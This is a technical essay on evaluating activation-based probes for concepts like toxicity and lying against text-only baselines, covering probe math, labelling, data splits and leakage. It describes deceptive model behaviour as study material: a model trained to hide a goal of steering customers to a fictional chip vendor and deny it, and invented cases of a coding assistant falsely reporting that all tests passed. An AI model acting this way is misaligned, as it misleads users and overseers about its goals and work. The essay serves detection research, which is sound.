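# Evaluating concept classifiers built from language model activations against black-box baselines

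## Concept classifiers built from activations, and what they are compared with

A concept classifier built from activations is a small statistical model that turns the numbers a language model computes while processing a text into a score for some concept, such as toxicity, falsehood or negative sentiment. The method grew out of research into what information neural networks hold at each stage of their computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces its simplest form to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Developers now use the method for monitoring too. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on requests for help with cyberattacks, and their experiments informed the classifiers that the company has since deployed in its Gemini models.

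The obvious alternative is to classify the text alone, using either a classifier that counts words or a second language model given suitable instructions. Whether activations are worth the extra effort depends on how well these text-based classifiers detect the same concept, so much of the work of evaluation is making the comparison fair.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to a running sum called the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers in the residual stream at one layer for one token. Llama-3.3-70B, the Meta model that McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) study in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers. The layers also use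 information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the word "bank" depends on whether "river" came before it.

A probe is a classifier trained on activations while the language model stays fixed. To build one, an evaluator collects labelled texts, some with the concept (the positives) and some without, then runs the language model on them and stores the activations.

The evaluator then has to choose which layer or layers to use. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's output could lead to serious harm. They compared many layers by cross-validation on their training data. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 and then fell slowly, and they used layer 31. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) use six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the network.

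The choice of tokens also matters. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses the last token alone, since by then the model has processed everything before it. To detect lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the answer "Yes." themselves. They score the activations over that exchange, do the same with "No.", and subtract one score from the other, which removes whatever the surrounding conversation adds to both scores.

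A detector that uses more than one token needs a pooling rule to turn many activations, or many per-token scores, into one. The rule can be the mean, the maximum, or the highest average over any short run of neighbouring tokens. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from the plain mean and two kinds of weighted mean, while the last token did consistently badly. Their explanation is that how high the stakes are often depends on the whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues found that the maximum worked better for very long prompts, where a few harmful lines barely affect the average. The best pooling rule probably depends on how the concept is spread over the text.

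With mean pooling, the linear probe is

p = σ(w · x̄ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x̄ is the average activation, w a vector of learned weights, b a learned constant, and p a number between 0 and 1. Training picks the w and b that make p high on the positives and low on the rest. The vector w is a concept direction, meaning its dot product with an activation is taken as the strength of the concept. The detector flags a text when p exceeds a threshold τ. Kramár and colleagues set τ on separate validation texts by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms on harmless traffic.

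In this example with invented values, a probe for negative sentiment classifies the sentence "The soup was awful". Activations have three numbers instead of thousands, and training has produced w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = −0.5.

| Token | Activation | w · activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| soup | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.0 |
| was | (0.1, 0.0, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| awful | (2.4, −0.8, 1.0) | 4.5 |

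The mean of the last column is 1.275. Averaging the activations first and then taking the dot product gives the same number. Adding b gives 0.775, and applying σ gives p = 0.68, so the detector flags the sentence at a threshold of 0.6. If the same sentence begins a forty-token review whose other 36 tokens score 0.1 each, the mean drops to about 0.22 and p to 0.43, and the detector misses it. Using the maximum instead of the mean would give p = 0.98 in both cases, but a single odd token in a friendly review could then trigger the detector.

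### Other ways to find a direction

Logistic regression, the training procedure just described, is one recipe for w. A simpler one is the mean-difference direction,

θ = μ₊ − μ₋,

the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, introduced it as "mass-mean probing" in a study of true and false statements. It takes two averages and a subtraction, with no optimisation at all. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, set out a variant that scores an activation x by σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x). Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and dividing by it discounts directions in which activations vary a great deal anyway. From the same data these recipes generally return different directions.

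The SAE-latent probe adds a step in between. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns, without any concept labels, to rewrite each activation as a few active features out of many. One such feature is a latent. The autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used for the model Gemma-2-9B have between about 16,000 and a million latents, one of which responds most strongly to the English phrase "living room". To build a probe they compute, for every latent i with value zᵢ,

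Dᵢ = | average zᵢ over positives − average zᵢ over negatives |,

keep the k latents with the largest Dᵢ (k was 16 or 128 in most of their experiments), and fit a logistic regression to those values alone:

p = σ(Σ wᵢzᵢ + b), with the sum over the k chosen latents.

These probes are appealing because a person can look up what each of their inputs responds to, but on average they did not beat ordinary probes across the 113 datasets tested.

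An attention-pooled probe learns the pooling rule together with the direction. It has two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ).

The vector v has the same role as w in the linear probe, and q determines each token's weight. If q is zero, all tokens have equal weight and the formula becomes mean pooling. Either vector can cause errors independently of the other. In one text that McKenzie and colleagues analyze, v gave the word "jammer" a high score, but q put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

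Probes can be larger than this. The strongest one in Hollinsworth and colleagues is a small transformer that works across tokens and layers at once, and it has no single direction to extract and test.

### Black-box baselines and levels of access

A black-box baseline is a competing detector that receives text but not the activations of the model under study. McKenzie and colleagues build two kinds from language models. For the prompted kind, they ask an off-the-shelf model to assess a conversation and compare the probabilities it assigns to a "high-stakes" and a "low-stakes" answer. For the fine-tuned kind, they replace a model's output layer with a classifier and train the whole network on the same examples used to train the probe. One prompted baseline is Llama-3.3-70B, the same model whose activations the probe uses. It still counts as black-box because it processes the conversation again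 as text, with new instructions.

Detectors can be ordered by how much information they receive from a model, from output text alone to activations. The most limited detectors receive only the messages a model sends and, if it acts as an agent, the actions it takes. Some of these sample several answers to one question and measure how well they agree. Detectors at the next level also receive the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, which may reveal an intention before the model acts on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish monitors that receive this reasoning from "action-only" monitors, and compare their probes with the action-only kind because they expect reasoning text to become less reliable in future models.

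The next level of access, before full activations, is the model's output probabilities, which are the likelihoods it assigns to the tokens it wrote or might have written. They make a finer self-report possible. Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it responded truthfully, and the log-probability is −0.4 for "Yes" and −1.2 for "No". The written answer would be "Yes", but the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes" is −0.8, which is far closer to an admission of untruthfulness than −6 would be. A detector can rank texts by this difference.

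Studies define black-box, gray-box and white-box access differently. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark for detecting fabricated answers, call text-only methods black-box, methods that use token probabilities gray-box, and methods that use hidden states white-box. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, have no middle category and classify both token probabilities and the probability a model gives to its own answer being true as white-box. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) classifies the few token probabilities that a commercial interface returns as black-box. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reserve "white-box" for full access, including weights and fine-tuning,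 so an auditor who could see only activations would have gray-box access.

Whether the claim "the probe beats every black-box method" covers a self-report based on probabilities depends on which of these vocabularies is used. It is therefore better for an evaluator to list what each competing method receives as input.

For some concepts, the level of access determines whether detection is possible. Toxicity is a property of the text, so a good enough text classifier can detect it without activations. Lying also depends on what the model has come to treat as true, which the text may not show. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared transcripts from two models trained to have known hidden goals. Both models deny having the same goal, but only one of them has it, so one denial is a lie and the other is honest. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, and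 the same words can be true from one model and false from the other, so a detector can't tell them apart from the text. Their best probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 99.5%. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 50% is chance.) A test like this should also be run with the roles reversed, so that the other model is the one lying, because the activations come from two differently trained models and a probe could score well by detecting a constant offset between them.

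### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that a direction "detects toxicity" may be claiming any of three things, and papers slide between them easily.

To support the modest claim that the detector classifies the concept, an evaluator needs to show that it accurately classifies labelled examples not used to build it, preferably from a different source.

A comparative claim is that the detector identifies the concept better than a text-based method, or with fewer resources. Supporting it requires testing the detector against strong text-based methods on the same examples and counting the resources each one uses.

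The causal claim is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. Only an intervention can support this claim. Changing the activations along that direction must change the output accordingly, and similar changes along other directions must not have the same effect.

The high-stakes probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on datasets quite unlike the training data, which is good evidence that they can classify conversations by stakes, but the largest prompted models scored higher. McKenzie and colleagues report that, at a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model baseline caught 55%. The probes use far less computation. The attention-pooled probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a prompted Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion, more than eight million times as many.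 This comparison leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations. A company already running the model has them anyway, but an outside auditor who had to run Llama just to obtain them would need nearly as much computation as for the prompted model.

Neither result shows whether Llama uses the direction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a model can carry information that its later layers never use, for instance as a leftover of earlier processing. If a model is translating an abusive email into French, a probe may find toxicity in its activations, but removing the toxicity from those activations might not change a word of the translation. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, listed intervention as the way to measure whether the original model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe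 into SAE latents and found that the latents best aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's answers.

The causal claim matters to someone who plans to change the model's behaviour by adding the probe's direction to its activations. A company that only wants an alarm can use a probe that relies on information the model itself doesn't use, provided the probe keeps working on new data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that draws on 500 concepts for each of its tasks, accordingly scores methods separately on detecting a concept and on steering the model with it.

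## Defining the concept and labelling the examples

All three claims are about a concept, but training and testing use only labels. If the labels for a toxicity probe mark every text that contains a swear word as toxic, training produces a detector of swearing, and a test set labelled the same way will make it look like an excellent toxicity detector. The labels determine what an evaluation measures, so the evaluator has to decide how examples should be labelled before comparing detectors.

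The possible labels for falsehood differ widely. "Detecting lies" could mean detecting false statements, statements that the model believes to be false, or attempts to deceive someone. In the invented cases below, a coding assistant runs fifty tests and reports the result to a user.

| What the assistant does | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreads a log with two failures and reports that all tests passed | Yes | No | No |
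| Knows that two tests failed and writes "all tests passed" because the user asked for a sample of a false report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knows that two tests failed and reports that all passed, so that the user accepts its code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongly believes that two tests failed and reports that all passed, so that the user accepts its code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports that 48 tests passed and omits the two failures, so that the user accepts its code | No | No | Yes |

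Each label applies to three of the five cases, but a detector that matches the "false" column perfectly gets four of the five wrong when scored against the "meant to deceive" column.

Someone checking news summaries for errors needs the "false" label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. Hollinsworth and colleagues focus on "knowing falsehoods", replies that assert at least one statement the model believes to be false. Their definition includes true statements that the model believes are false, and excludes misleading truths. EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, warns that deception in long agent tasks may consist of omission or distorted reporting, which is harder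 to label because no single claim is clearly false.

### Evidence that a model believes something

To label knowing falsehoods, an evaluator needs to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that a model believes a statement in a given context if it meets any of three criteria.

**Contextual evidence** means that the conversation contains clear evidence for s. In one example, a customer asks whether their account is in good standing. The assistant looks it up and gets an error showing blocked access, a compliance hold and a fraud review, but replies that the account is in good standing. Anyone can label this reply from the transcript, and the label holds for any model able to understand the error. The training dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts built from cases like this one and cases where s is common knowledge.

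**Neutral elicitation** is for contexts that push the model towards denying s. The evaluator removes the pressure with the smallest possible change and checks that the model then asserts s with high probability. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice exam questions ten times without pressure and kept a question only if all ten answers had the same letter. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer, and counted a switch as a knowing falsehood.

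Ten identical answers are good evidence that a model isn't guessing, since a model choosing at random among four options would pass on about one in 262,000 questions. They are weaker evidence that the model is certain, because a model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time would still pass on 35% of questions. The test also can't rule out that the hint changed the model's belief about which answer is correct, which would make the new answer honest.

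A model has a **training-instilled belief** in a statement s when it did well in training on material it could fit only by treating s as true. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. They label the denial a lie because they know the training gave the model that goal.

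This criterion seems to me the least secure of the three, and the Bird Labs model itself shows why.

When the model's instructions mark the user as a free-tier customer, the model behaves as it did before the training, and the probe almost never flagged its denials. The authors suggest that in this role the model doesn't believe it has the goal. They may be right, but the probe can't fail if an evaluator changes the label whenever the probe disagrees with it, so changing the label requires evidence that doesn't come from the probe.

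### Keeping only what the model knows

Evaluators also use neutral questions to keep honest mistakes out of the positive examples. In MASK, a benchmark of model honesty by Ren and colleagues, the evaluator first asks a neutral question, such as when the Eiffel Tower was completed, and then asks again under pressure, for example from a boss who insists on 1905. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained honesty probes on the answers given under pressure, but only for questions the model had first answered correctly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a similar rule from the dataset Liars' Bench, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

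Such a filter drops every question on which the model is mistaken, so the results don't cover a model that holds a wrong belief and lies about it. It can also let through cases where the model has hardly any opinion. For a test on emails, Tyagi and Heimersheim asked the model whether each message was spam and computed

d = logit("Yes") − logit("No"),

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. They kept spam with d > 0 and legitimate mail with d < 0. A spam message with d = 0.05 passes, although the model then prefers "Yes" to "No" by only about 51 to 49. The authors acknowledge this and propose requiring |d| > δ for some positive δ. Setting δ = 2 would demand odds of more than 7 to 1.

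The filter also makes it meaningless to compare a probe with the model's self-report. It leaves only emails that the model classifies correctly when asked, so the same yes/no prompt would score 100% on the test set by construction. This is not a problem when Tyagi and Heimersheim compare probes with each other, but an evaluator comparing a probe with self-report should use the unfiltered emails. In either case, the evaluator should report how many emails the filter removed.

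### Instructions, borrowed text and judges

Telling a model to lie is the easiest way to collect lies, but labels based only on the instruction are wrong whenever the model disobeys, and a probe can then score well by detecting the instruction. EleutherAI avoided this by taking only cases where the model was told to lie and computing the mean difference in activations between those where it lied and those where it stayed honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues include transcripts in which the assistant answers truthfully despite a system prompt telling it to lie, and others in which it lies despite being told to be truthful.

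Many datasets use off-policy text, which is text that the model under study didn't write, such as the emails in the spam test or another model's answers. Off-policy text is suitable for spam or toxicity, which are properties of the text. It is indirect evidence for lying, because a model that processes a false statement pasted into its own turn has not chosen to make it. A probe trained on such examples may detect false text whoever wrote it. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also needed tests on text written by the models they probe, because FIBS is almost entirely off-policy for those models. None of them contributed more than 3% of its transcripts.

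LLM judges can label far more text than people can. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 score each answer to politically sensitive questions for deception, from 0 to 100. They used only answers that scored above 90 or below 10, which makes the labels cleaner but removes the half-truths that a deployed detector would also face. They estimate that 0.74% of FIBS labels are wrong, based on the judgments of another model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate misses any mistake that Fable shares with the original labels.

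A judge may also know more than the model it is judging. EleutherAI's best text-only detector used the judge's own answer to a question as a stand-in for what the other model knew. A judge that labels examples this way will count an honest mistake as a lie whenever the judge knows the correct answer.

The most serious problem arises when the judge that supplied the labels is also used as a baseline, because its errors then count as correct. Suppose every detector gives a yes/no verdict on 1,000 texts. The labelling judge misclassifies 100 of them. A probe misclassifies 80, including 8 that the judge also got wrong, as expected if their errors were unrelated. A second judge, from the same model family as the first, misclassifies 120 and shares 60 of those errors with it.

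| Detector | Errors | Errors shared with the labelling judge | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling judge | 100 | 100 | 90% | 100% |
| Second judge | 120 | 60 | 88% | 90% |
| Probe | 80 | 8 | 92% | 83.6% |

The probe is the best of the three and comes last. It loses credit for the 92 texts where it is right and the labelling judge is wrong, and gains credit for only the 8 where both are wrong. In general,

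measured accuracy = 1 − ε − e + 2s,

where ε is the error rate of the labels, e that of the detector, and s the share of all texts on which both are wrong. The formula also shows why using a different judge as the baseline is not enough if the two tend to make the same mistakes. A probe trained on the judge's labels can pick up some of those mistakes too, which raises its measured score.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report a real case of this kind. They tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, after verifying each belief in the model's reasoning text. The detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues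 attribute the judge's result partly to the verification, which favoured beliefs readable in the reasoning.

One remedy is to give the labeller information that no competing detector has. When Hollinsworth and colleagues label denials of a hidden goal, they tell the labeller what the goal is. However, they filter the examples with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, keeping only the lies it flags and the honest denials it doesn't. That monitor would get a perfect score on the filtered data, so it could not serve as a baseline there.

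### Relabelling a grammar dataset

Even long-established labels can be doubtful. CoLA is a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues examined an SAE latent that responds to ungrammatical text and noticed that many of the sentences on which it disagreed with CoLA did look ungrammatical. For example, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. They found similar sentences with an ordinary logistic regression probe.

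GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B then judged 1,000 random sentences, and their majority vote contradicted the CoLA label for 25% of them. In an earlier check that CoLA's creators ran with native speakers, the figure was 13%.

Kantamneni and colleagues next tested three classifiers against the vote: logistic regression on activations, a probe on 128 SAE latents, and the single latent. Over the whole test set, all three were about as accurate as the original labels. On the disputed sentences, the single latent did best, the 128-latent probe came second, and logistic regression did much worse than either.

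This doesn't show that the single latent is the best judge of grammar. There are only two possible labels, so a classifier that agrees with the vote on a disputed sentence must disagree with CoLA. A classifier that has learned CoLA's labels faithfully must therefore do badly on these sentences, and a single latent has the least capacity to fit those labels, right or wrong. The vote also makes mistakes, such as rejecting "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is a literary but grammatical inversion. The 25% is a rate of disagreement, so the share of CoLA labels that are wrong could be lower.

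Wrong labels limit which scores an evaluator can interpret. If the label errors are random and unrelated to the detector's, then s = ε × e, and a detector with true accuracy a has an expected measured accuracy of

ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same formula holds for AUROC. If 25% of labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 75% and one with 90% accuracy scores 70%, so a ten-point difference shrinks to five. If 2% are wrong, a perfect detector scores 98%, and a score of 99% on a large test set suggests that the detector has learned the labellers' mistakes. Wrong labels affect results at strict thresholds even more. If 1% of the texts labelled negative are really positives, a perfect detector that is allowed a 1% false alarm rate will use up the whole allowance by correctly flagging those texts.

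Random errors in the training labels are easier to deal with, because an evaluator can still measure the resulting probe against clean test labels. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of their training labels and kept the test labels intact. They could not use validation data to choose between methods, because those labels were corrupted too. SAE probes performed no better than logistic regression. An evaluator who can carefully label only some examples should start with the test set.

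### Whether deception labels are well founded

Labelling assumes that each example has a correct label, which some researchers doubt is always true for deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that researchers dispute whether models form coherent, detectable representations of their own states and goals, citing Levinstein and Herrmann's discussion of the problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024). Smith and colleagues argue that the field currently lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty.

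Misleading behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell a reflex from a plan, an experimenter has to vary the situation, for instance by making the listener sceptical, and see whether the behaviour adapts.

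Roleplay also makes responses hard to label. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice, and assured the President that the documents were safe. This is dishonest by MASK's rule, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models how likely such prompts were to appear in deployment, all except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than real prompts.

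Prompts may also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under questioning, and Smith and colleagues think its belief about itself had changed. But after a MASK prompt, an instruction to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify as Gemini again. If prompts can change beliefs, a model's answer to a neutral question may not show what it believes under pressure. Neutral elicitation and the MASK filter are both based on the assumption that it does.

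The more general problem behind these cases is that when two of a language model's statements conflict, there may be no other evidence of which one it believes. People infer what an animal believes from what it does and wants. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, and a model that only converses can act only by making more statements.

Hollinsworth and colleagues drop intent from the definition, which they say avoids many of these problems but not all. Smith and colleagues agree that knowing falsehoods are easier to collect. But they object that training can also produce false statements by reflex, and that it is unclear whether a character's lines in a roleplay count as false. These objections apply least to contextual evidence, because an assistant that has just received a fraud-review error has little reason to think the account is fine.

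Another option is to label examples from the model's reasoning text. If a model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is hardly in doubt, and Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But this method labels all unstated deception as honest, so it can't show whether a detector would catch any. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained partly address the worry about beliefs, because the models' hidden beliefs also carried over to tasks outside the training. That is better evidence than the training alone, which Smith and colleagues note sometimes fails to implant a belief. However, the method still selects beliefs that appear in the reasoning. Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say, although such behaviour often has several explanations.

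A company monitoring its own agents doesn't need to answer most of these questions, because it wants to know when an agent has misreported a tool result, whatever the agent believed. A probe tested on contextual labels can support that use, and can accurately be described as detecting replies that contradict the conversation. Calling it a detector of strategic deception would require testing it on examples that, according to Smith and colleagues, nobody has yet.

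## Choosing the held-out data

Evaluators hold out some labelled examples to estimate how well the detector will do on new text. Even with careful labels, this estimate can be misleading if the detector trained on the same examples or close copies of them. The evaluator first removes duplicates, then splits the remaining examples by source, template, topic or conversation. Next, the evaluator uses validation data to settle every choice about the probe, and scores the test set once. Finally, the evaluator tests the detector on sources, styles and languages absent from training.

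### Removing duplicates and splitting by group

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing texts while ignoring case and spacing. Near-copies need a looser comparison, such as the share of five-word sequences that two texts have in common. The evaluator should compare the texts as the model processed them. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained probes to pick which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. An earlier version of the study shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, which removed the final replies, the only part that differed within a pair. As a result, 7.7% of the held-out pairs had two identical inputs.

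Examples can also share a template without being copies. Suppose an evaluator writes 200 sentence templates for a toxicity dataset, 100 toxic and 100 harmless, and fills each with ten place names to get 2,000 rows. One toxic template is "Nobody from [place] deserves a vote", and one harmless template is "The last train from [place] was late". A random row split puts 1,600 rows in the training set and 400 in the test set. On average, about seven of the nine other rows from a test row's template are in the training set. A grouped split puts all the rows from 160 templates in the training set and all the rows from the other 40 in the test set, with the same row counts.

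| Invented detector | Accuracy, row split | Accuracy, grouped split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remembers the label of each training template and guesses on new ones | 100% | 50% |
| Remembers training templates and is right on 70% of new ones | 100% | 70% |

The row split gives both detectors a perfect score, although one of them has learned nothing about toxicity. The grouped split gives them different scores. It also shows how little test data there is. The 400 rows come from 40 templates, so they are closer to 40 independent examples than to 400.

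The group should be the largest unit whose members share something that could predict the label. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares classifiers that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. Its data include replies from 16 models to the same questions, and a question that draws a harmful reply from one model may well draw one from another. The researchers therefore kept all replies to a question on the same side of the split, then balanced harmful and safe replies across the parts. If some examples share a question and others share a template, an evaluator can link every pair that shares either and treat each set of linked examples as one group. The evaluator can then check the split by listing the groups on each side and confirming that none appears on both.

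Randomly splitting tokens from one text between training and test data can also inflate a probe's score. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), a model processes symbols from a random process with hidden states, and a probe estimates what those symbols imply about the current state. In slow processes, the correct estimate barely changes from one token to the next. For one such process and the model Qwen3.5-9B, the probe explained 88% of the variance when test tokens were randomly mixed among the training tokens, 64% when all test tokens came later in the sequence, and 74% when whole sequences were held out. The median over 240 combinations of model and process fell by less than two percentage points, so an average can hide severe leakage in individual cases.

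Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset made up of pairs of near-copies with opposite labels. A random row split can separate a pair between the training and test sets, so the training example most similar to a test example has the wrong label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4% with this split, far below chance. It was 56% when pairs stayed together, and the best layer reached about 88%. A split that separates pairs is useless for choosing a layer, because it lowers a probe's score when the probe relies on similarity to the training text.

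Kirin's first version drew its test rows from the training pairs and also shortened text incorrectly. A probe on the difference between two replies' activations scored 84.5%, and a probe that labelled replies one at a time scored 21.75%, which seemed to show that the model stores preference only as a comparison. Splitting the data by pair and correcting the shortening changed the scores to 61.5% and 54.9%, which no longer supported that conclusion.

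Grouping doesn't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests probes that detect errors in reasoning traces, many of which are variants of the same base problem. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 for any of five models. Testing a probe both with and without grouping takes little compute, and a difference this small is good evidence that the probe hasn't simply memorised the shared problems.

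### Choosing layer, pooling and regularisation

Training fits a probe's weights, but the evaluator has to choose the layer, the pooling rule and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. With twenty layers, three pooling rules and ten penalty strengths, there are 600 possible probes, and the best score among them is partly due to luck.

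Choosing among even 16 candidates by their test scores inflates the winner's score. If all 16 are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest will on average be about 0.05 above the true value. Probes scored on the same texts share some of their errors, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it. Choosing the winner on validation data and then reporting its score on the test set avoids the problem.

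Kantamneni and colleagues used validation AUROC to choose among ten settings for each probing method, and then to choose between methods. SAE probes therefore got credit only where someone without the test labels would have picked them. The researchers had earlier used average test scores to decide which autoencoders to study, but this should have favoured the SAE probes, so it doesn't undermine the finding that they brought no consistent gain.

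An evaluator who changes the probe after a disappointing test result has turned the test set into validation data and needs a new test set. It also helps to write down the rule for judging a result before running the test. Before comparing two small networks, Kirin decided that the second would count as better only if the 95% interval for its lead lay entirely above zero. If the interval lay entirely below one percentage point, Kirin would conclude that the second network had no advantage larger than that. The lead was 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4, which met neither condition, so Kirin reports the question as unresolved.

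Validation data from the training source can lead to a poor choice of layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared lie-detection probes on Llama-3.3-70B, choosing the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC for each probe. For most probes, this layer was near the middle of the network, but for two it was layer 4 or 5 out of 80. The researchers replaced those two choices with layers 22 and 36, which did best on a separate set of role-play deceptions. If a detector has to work on new sources, it makes sense to validate it on a source that appears in neither the training set nor the test set.

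### Hard negatives, matched pairs and length

A clean split doesn't remove accidental cues that run through a whole dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found such a cue in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT-3.5. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probes used only the last token. A single SAE latent that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82. Ordinary logistic regression had picked up the cue too, and was most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

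Every held-out text from this collection has the same cue, so a high test score doesn't show that the classifier has learned the concept. An evaluator can trim the ends of all texts in the same way and retrain the classifier. A text classifier restricted to surface features would show how much of the score such cues can explain.

Hard negatives are examples that resemble positives but lack the concept. For toxicity, they could include a news report that quotes an insult. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for deception. The prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson and encourages it to play down problems. A customer then asks whether the company knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but a probe trained on general instructions to be honest or deceptive flags the answer as deceptive.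 A test set whose honest replies all answer neutral questions would not reveal this error.

A matched pair is two examples meant to differ only in the concept, such as an honest and a dishonest reply to the same prompt. A classifier can't infer the label from the shared prompt, but it can still use anything else that differs consistently between the replies. Kirin's first version tested a network that received both replies at once, always with the preferred one first, and the network was about 95% accurate. With the order reversed, its accuracy was 19.2%. The network had mostly learned to prefer whichever reply came first, and averaging its scores over both orders brought its accuracy to 64.7%.

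Length needs a separate check, because many datasets have longer texts in one class. Suppose 300 positives and 100 negatives are short, 200 of each are of medium length, and 100 positives and 300 negatives are long. A rule that labels short texts positive and long ones negative, and guesses on the rest, is right 67% of the time. Keeping 100 of each class from the short texts, 200 from the medium ones and 100 from the long ones lowers the rule's accuracy to 50%, but discards a third of the data. Matching the classes within narrower length bands removes more of the length difference between them.

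If length predicts little, balancing may not be worth that loss. In Kirin's data, picking the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time and the probe was right 61.5% of the time, so length alone can't explain the probe's accuracy. Kirin cautions that this doesn't rule out the probe relying on length in some less direct way.

### New languages, templates and styles

A probe that passes all these checks may still fail on a new kind of text. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" in a sentence with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC was only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test prompts into French. They also tried the phrase in 15 languages, and the latent did not respond to the French version at all. Held-out English data could not have revealed this failure, however carefully it was chosen.

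They ran seven more tests of this kind, including some with altered names or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression. To test whether irrelevant latents were the cause, the researchers had a language model rank the eight latents of the living-room probe by relevance and dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC in French by only 0.024. The main problem was that the most relevant latent responds to the English words.

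Held-out data on a new topic is a weak test if it uses the same template as the training data. *Rift* (2026) reports probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about two others. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six pairs of training and test subjects. But all the examples shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it. A stricter test would use lies produced in a different way.

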